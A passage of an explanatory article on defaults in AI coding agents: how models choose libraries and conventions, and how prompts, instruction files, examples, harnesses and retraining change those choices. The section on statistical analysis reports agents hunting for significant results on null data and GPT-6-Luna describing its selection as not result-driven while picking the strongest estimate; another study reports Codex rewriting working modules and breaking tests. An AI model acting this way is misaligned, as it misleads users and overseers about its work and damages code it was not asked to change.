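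The remaining explanation is that a designer chose the default. The best evidence for this is a written instruction. Claude Code's system prompt from October 2026 includes an instruction to default to Claude models when building AI applications. That fits what Ong and Vikati saw in July, although the prompt may have been different then. Designers can also create a default less directly, such as through the examples they select for post-training, but testers outside the company usually cannot see this.

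These readings can all be partly true. A designer may notice a default that arose from statistics, approve of it and reinforce it until it becomes stable.

### Consistency, evidence and self-description

Rewording a question or reordering its options can help test whether a model has a stable preference. If the model's choice changes, there may be no preference to explain. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on matters of coding taste, using code that experts had annotated. The models had difficulty recognising the same preference when it appeared as a description and as code, and the position of an option strongly affected their answers. Commercial models were less affected by position but were still inconsistent.

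The result can also depend on how preference is measured. In the test of Java bugs, the models wrote the bug far more often than the fix, yet two measures based on token probabilities consistently favoured the fix. Anyone who says a model "prefers" one version should therefore say which measure they used.

High consistency is weaker evidence about whether a default reflects a value than low consistency is. A model that gives pandas a 99% probability will pick it almost every time, whether that probability comes from public code or deliberate training.

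Another test is to give the model a good reason to choose something else, such as a requirement that the default cannot meet, and see whether its choice changes. The reason should be true and relevant, because a model may be right to ignore an invented one. The tester should also repeat the test without the harness, since an instruction in the harness can make a model look committed to an option.

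The last test compares what a model recommends with what it does. The programming languages that models recommended often differed from the ones they used in their code, so a model's explanation of its own choices also calls for caution.

### Political personas and significant results

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, preprint dated November 2026) applies all three tests to a different kind of default, the choice of statistical analysis. The researchers first repeated an earlier experiment on whether immigration reduces support for welfare programmes. They told agents to adopt a view for or against immigration and gave them all the same data.

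Personas affected the results that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents reported. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona, so these models' choice of analysis was stable under this kind of political pressure.

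It was not independent of the results. The researchers created data from an imaginary employment programme that had no effect on anything, and asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". The agents could choose from nine outcomes measured at two times, and could also vary the group of people and the calculation. They reported a significant result in these shares of runs:

| Agent's model | Significant results |
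|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Choosing the best of 18 independent tests would give a false result in about 60% of cases, so GPT-6-Luna's rate suggests a wider search.

To measure this selection, the researchers let an agent choose an analysis, then started it again on random parts of the data. They recorded how often it chose the same analysis again when that analysis looked at least as significant as before, and how often it did so overall. The selection multiplier for analysis *q* is

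$$\lambda=\frac{P(\text{agent chooses } q\mid p_q\le u)}{P(\text{agent chooses } q)}$$

where *p<sub>q</sub>* is the *p*-value of the analysis on the new data and *u* is its original *p*-value. A multiplier of 1 means that the result did not influence the choice.

The researchers asked GPT-6-Luna to analyze the real immigration data for a pro-immigration think tank and "lead with the most compelling finding". It reported that immigration was associated with lower support for helping the unemployed, a result such a client would not want. When run again, the model chose this analysis in 79 of 500 cases where the result looked at least as strong and in 32 of 500 where it looked weaker, a multiplier of 2.42.

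In its log, GPT-6-Luna described its further tests as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". Contrary to this description, it then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". This does not make the finding false, since the *p*-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030 after correction, still below 0.05.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better on data about minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants. It declined to lead with the most statistically compelling result, and its multiplier was close to 1, so its behaviour matched what it said. It recognised the well-known source of the data in 18.7% of its logs, but its multiplier stayed close to 1 when the researchers disguised the data. On the imaginary programme, however, it reported significant results in 74% of runs, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of a general value.

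The restaurant data also shows a default combining with selection for significant results. Agents running GPT-6-Luna often measured employment as full-time-equivalent staff without managers. When another measure gave a more significant result, they still chose this one 39% of the time, and Gunsilius and colleagues describe it as a default choice. But agents chose every measure at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result.

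The prompts asked for something compelling, which in published research often means a significant result. The agents may have been following that request, repeating a habit common in scientific writing, or both, so these results don't show that they value significance for its own sake. Asking for the most accurate analysis of the same data, without mentioning a compelling finding, would help separate these explanations.

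### What a default cannot show about intent

The same pick rate can result from a deliberate instruction, a side effect of training or an accident of the test. Ong and Vikati write of their own study, "We measure outputs, not intent." Running the test more times gives a more precise estimate of the pick rate, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended that rate.

This applies even to politically sensitive results. If other researchers confirmed that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet, that would show that the wording affects the code, but not that anyone planned to sabotage software. Similarly, if a model rarely picks its developer's own services, that doesn't prove the developer never tried to promote them, since the attempt might have failed.

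Evidence of intent has to come from what people wrote or did. System prompts, instructions to the people who rate answers, reward rules and internal messages can show that a company wanted a default. A public report of the problem also matters, because a company that knows about a default and keeps it has made a decision, even if the default began by accident. The company may have a good reason for keeping it, such as the cost of retraining or the risk of making the model worse at other tasks.

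## Changing a default

There are six main ways to change a default, listed here from the cheapest to the most costly.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the choice in the request | Any user | Repeating it in every request |
| Write it in an instruction file | Anyone who can edit the project or their own settings | Keeping the file up to date |
| Place an example in the repository | Anyone who can edit the project's code | Writing it, and perhaps rewriting older code |
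| Make the agent ask | Users and harness makers | The user's time and attention |
| Change the harness | Its maker, or users if they can configure it | Engineering and retesting |
| Retrain the model | Its maker, or anyone who has the weights and enough computing power | Data, computing and possible side effects |

### State the choice in the request

A user can settle an open choice by naming an option, such as Python's built-in csv module, or narrow it by stating a requirement that the default can't meet.

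Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested how well such instructions work when the existing code points the other way. They ran four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and with Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and with GPT-6 Sol. Most of the 5,625 runs used a small task-management service written in Python. The agents had to add an endpoint, which is an address where other programs can request data. For each of six decisions, two implementations would pass the same tests:

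| Decision | Agents' default | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a field | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Name of a true-or-false field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Format of an ID | A number: `1` | Text: `"1"` |
| Shape of the response | The data alone | The data inside a wrapper called `data` |
| Response to a missing item | Return an error directly | Pass the error to a central handler |
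| Choice of a priority label | Look it up in a dictionary | Work through a chain of conditions |

The researchers removed all the existing endpoints to find the defaults. The agents then chose the option in the middle column in 359 of 360 runs, even though they used models from two companies and ran in two harnesses.

The researchers next restored six endpoints and wrote them all the opposite way from a chosen target. In the request, they stated the target and wrote that this instruction took precedence over the existing code. They tested two agents on two of the decisions. The agents used the target and passed the tests in 59 of 60 runs with the instruction, and in none of 60 without it.

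Users can't ask for a specific option if they don't know there is a decision to make. Asking also fails when the model can't use the requested option, as when GPT-5 could not write an unusual tree traversal. Vague instructions are less reliable than specific ones. General appeals to fairness did not stop models from replacing services, and they sometimes increased social bias in generated code.

### Write it in an instruction file

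Users can avoid repeating a rule by putting it in a project's instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness gives to the model in every session. When Zhu and colleagues moved their rule from the request to this file, the agents followed it and passed the tests in all 60 runs. The researchers also tried a rule about the response wrapper in four open-source projects, written in Python, Go and TypeScript, where it raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

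Instruction files can also change which tools agents use. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Projects that mention uv probably already rely on it, so the file may not explain the whole gap. The files did not significantly change how many tasks the agents solved, but they raised costs by over 20% on average. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* therefore recommends including only specific instructions that the repository doesn't already contain.

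Results from everyday projects are more mixed. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 6,541 changes by agents in 268 projects against the projects' written instructions. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never.

A rule may fail because it never reaches the model. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents opened a project's separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs when nobody pointed it out. Harnesses also differ in which instruction files they load. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the Hermes harness uses only the first instruction file it finds, so a rule in CLAUDE.md has no effect if the project also contains AGENTS.md.

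Compliance can also fall during a long session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) asked Claude Code to begin every function with a particular comment and analysed 1,650 sessions. The length of the configuration file, the position of the rule and a contradictory rule elsewhere had no detectable effect. But the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. If an agent complied 90% of the time in its first function, a steady fall at this rate would bring compliance to 83% by the eleventh. The actual decline was uneven, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis, so the finding needs a separate test.

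Agents can also follow an instruction file too closely. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 Python projects whose instruction files described outdated conventions. For example, a file might require `print` for status messages although all the existing code used logging. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also changed working modules to fit the outdated conventions, which broke the original tests in 17 of those runs.

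Xu and Wu largely fixed this by adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, instructing the agent to follow the existing code when the code and documentation disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped. However, the documentation was the outdated source in every project they tested. If a team writes a rule to move away from its existing code, the same sentence would probably make the agent keep following the old code. The team could avoid this by stating its intention in the rule, for example "new code uses logging, even where older files use `print`".

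### Place an example in the repository

Existing code can override a default without any written rule. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs when all six endpoints used the option that agents did not choose by default.

The location of the examples mattered a great deal. Three of the six existing endpoints handled tasks, like the new one, and the other three handled projects. The researchers changed some files in one group and left all other files with the opposite pattern. The table shows how often the new endpoint matched the changed files, pooled over the six decisions and four agents.

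| Files changed | Task files | Project files |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 21% | 0% |
| Two of three | 49% | 0% |
| All three | 96% | 4% |

Even among the task files, the location of the examples could matter more than their number. Sonnet 4.6 copied a field name in 11 of 15 runs when the only example was in the file that lists tasks, but in none of 15 when there were two examples, in the files that create and update tasks. Like the listing file, the new endpoint retrieved task data, so the agent may have copied the file that did the most similar job, but the experiment does not establish the reason. For Opus 4.8, moving the examples of ID formats had no detectable effect.

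These prompts asked agents to follow the project's conventions, so the percentages may be higher than for an ordinary request. In the open-source projects, which had no guidance about the choice, agents matched the nearby error handling in all 945 usable runs. For the response wrapper, the paper reports that agents followed nearby code 85% of the time, but in about half of those runs the nearby code had no wrapper, so following it meant keeping the default. When the nearby code had a wrapper, agents used one in 148 of 210 runs, or 70%.

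An example in the request was less reliable than a written rule and worked in 38 of 60 runs. GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, while Sonnet 4.6 followed it in 8 of 15 runs for the response wrapper and never for the ID format. The written rule included a statement that it had priority and the example did not, so the comparison can't show whether that statement or the use of prose instead of code made the difference.

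Adding one example is therefore easy but unreliable, and converting all the nearby code can take a lot of work. Zhu and colleagues studied small coding conventions rather than libraries or cloud services, where a single example might have a different effect.

### Make the agent ask

Asking the user is most useful when neither the request nor the repository settles a decision. In one small test, agents had to add an "expedite" priority to a program with one queue for returns and another for a warehouse. Nothing specified whether the new priority should apply to one queue or both. Agents had a question tool and instructions to use it if an ambiguity prevented a defensible solution.

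Agents asked in five of nine runs. In the other four they changed the code without asking, twice for returns only and twice for both queues. All four versions passed every test, because nobody had decided where the priority should apply, so no test could check it. In an earlier round, the request stated where the priority applied, and the agents complied in all 12 runs. The result shows that agents can miss a necessary question but not how often, because the 95% Wilson interval for five of nine is 27% to 81% and the runs came from three different combinations of model and harness.

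*CONTRA* (2026) likewise reports that methods letting the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. Telling agents to ask about everything would not be a good solution either. Mitsui's reviews listed a median of seven possible ambiguities even for small tasks, and a user asked seven questions about a short program may stop reading them carefully.

A simple rule is to ask when

$$p\,L>q$$

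where *p* is the chance that the default is wrong, *L* is the cost of correcting it later and *q* is the cost of the question, including the delay. Suppose that a question costs the user two minutes. If changing a chart's colour later would take one minute, asking is never worthwhile. If moving to another database would take 20 hours, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong choice is above about 0.2%. These numbers are invented, and a real agent can only estimate them.

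The rule also assumes that the user can answer. Someone who has never heard of password hashing can't usefully choose between bcrypt and PBKDF2, and a secure default will help them more than a question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model to ask relevant questions that users can answer. The model matched GPT-5's performance on incomplete software requests with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

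When a decision is easy to reverse, an agent can make the choice itself and list it in its final reply. The user can then correct the choice, and the work isn't held up by a question.

### Change the harness

A harness maker can change a default for every user at once by editing the system prompt, the tool descriptions or the skills. The 72-point gap between Claude Code and the bare API in *The Quiet Bundling* suggests that such edits could have a large effect, though nobody has tested removing only the skill suspected of causing the gap.

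A harness can also enforce a rule with a program that checks the agent's work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a tool that turns rules from AGENTS.md into such checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. A check could reject any change that adds an unapproved package, but the agent might then write its own, possibly worse, version of the package. A program also can't easily check a rule such as "use a library only when it makes the code clearer".

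Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, tested a different change to the harness. Their experiments concern the tools that an agent calls while it works, such as a weather service, and not the code it writes. They collected ten groups of five interchangeable tools and wrote 100 requests for each group. They measured bias as

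$$\delta=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i-\frac1K\right|$$

where *K* is the number of tools and *P<sub>i</sub>* is the share of picks that tool *i* received. A value of 0.34 means that 34% of the picks would have to move to other tools to make the shares equal. The researchers used the same formula to measure whether a model favoured particular positions in the list, and averaged the two results. All seven models in the main comparison showed substantial bias, with averages between 0.25 and 0.38.

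To reduce it, a smaller model first removed the tools that could not do the job, and a program then picked one of the remaining tools at random. The results for GPT-4.1 mini were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bias toward particular tools | 0.338 | 0.108 |
| Bias toward list positions | 0.422 | 0.079 |
| Average | 0.380 | 0.094 |

In a separate test of the filter, 99.6% of the tools it kept were suitable, but it kept only 88.6% of the suitable ones. It returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests. The random step can't select a suitable tool that the filter has removed.

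Picking at random suits a single call to a weather service better than a choice of library. A program may depend on a library for years, and a random pick for each new file could leave a project with three libraries that do the same job.

### Retrain the model

Retraining can change a default in every harness, including for users who never write instructions. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly described one language-detection service. The model initially picked that service 0.6% of the time. This rose to 12.2% after a third of the training, but only to 12.8% by the end.

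The experiment created a preference, so it does not show how easily training could remove one. It also concerned tool calls, and the service never became the model's main choice. A maker who retrains a model to use a different library has to check that the model still writes working code with that library and that its other abilities have not suffered. A new default can also become outdated, and changing it again means more training.

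### The planned test of build-or-buy decisions

Much of this evidence concerns coding conventions or tool calls, so it is still unclear how well the remedies change which libraries an agent installs. The 2026 study protocol *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* describes an experiment that would address this, but no results appear to have been published.

The researchers plan to give Claude Code and Codex five projects, including a web server and a message broker, each in five stages and in both Python and JavaScript. At each stage, the agent can write a feature itself or install a library. The nine hypotheses cover these questions:

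- whether a general preference in an instruction file changes the decision, and whether it works better there than in a skill
- whether a tool for searching libraries leads agents to install more of them
- whether agents ask about libraries when the harness requires approval for their actions
- whether a prohibition works better than a preference
- whether agents concentrate on certain libraries when told to use one without being given a name
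- whether lists of approved or forbidden libraries change the choice
- whether agents name every library they add, and name only real libraries that the code uses

The main design has one run for each combination of agent, project, stage, language and setting. In a preliminary test, the researchers will repeat 20 combinations five times each. If fewer than 80% of these combinations give the same decision every time, the main design will use three runs per combination.

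One criterion for the concentration hypothesis may need changing. It requires the most common library to be the same in Python and JavaScript, but the two languages mostly use different libraries. An agent could pick the same library every time within each language and still fail the criterion.

### Why equal pick rates can be the wrong target

The protocol does not treat equal pick rates as unbiased, because that would assume the libraries are equally suitable. If programs worked 95% of the time with one library, 90% with a second and 60% with a third, picking each library equally often would produce working programs about 82% of the time, compared with 95% for always picking the first.

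Equal rates can also hide bad choices. If half of the projects in a test need a database server and the other half need a single-file database, a model that chooses wrongly every time will still pick each kind half of the time. The tester should therefore judge each choice against what that project needs.

Picking each option equally often makes more sense when the options are interchangeable and the concern is fair treatment of competing companies. Even then, a user may benefit from one consistent choice. If a model favors its own provider's products, the rate at which unaffiliated models pick them is a better target than an equal split, because it accounts for differences in popularity and quality.

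### A before-and-after test

1. Write down which choices are acceptable for each task and why, before applying the remedy.
2. Include tasks for which the old default is the right choice. Otherwise a remedy that simply bans it will look perfect.
3. Run the same tasks with and without the remedy during the same period, using the same model and harness versions unless the remedy changes one of them. Start every run from a clean copy of the project.
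4. Check that the program works and, separately, which option it uses.
5. Count a run as a success only if the program passes its tests and makes an acceptable choice. Zhu and colleagues scored their written rules in much the same way.
6. Compare the results task by task, and record any other changes, such as new dependencies, security flaws, extra questions or higher costs.

The combined score is necessary because separate averages can't show how often both conditions hold. If 80% of programs work and 80% reflect an acceptable choice, the share that meet both conditions could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

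Suppose that a team adds the rule "avoid pandas unless the task needs it" to its instruction file. It tests the rule on 40 tasks for which plain Python is enough and 20 that call for pandas, with one run per task before and after (invented numbers):

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Python is enough: program works | 38 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Plain Python is enough: program works without pandas | 9 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
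| Task calls for pandas: program works and uses it | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Among the first 40 tasks, successes rise by 52.5 percentage points. If 22 tasks improve and one gets worse, the paired calculation gives a 95% interval of about 35 to 70 points. But four more programs in that group fail their tests, and the agent now also avoids pandas in some tasks that call for it, so the pick rate alone would overstate the rule's benefit.

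The team could reword the rule to name which tasks justify pandas, such as joining several large tables. It should then test the new wording on fresh tasks, because the results on the old tasks influenced it. The tests are worth repeating with and without the rule after each major model or harness update, since a newer agent may no longer need it.
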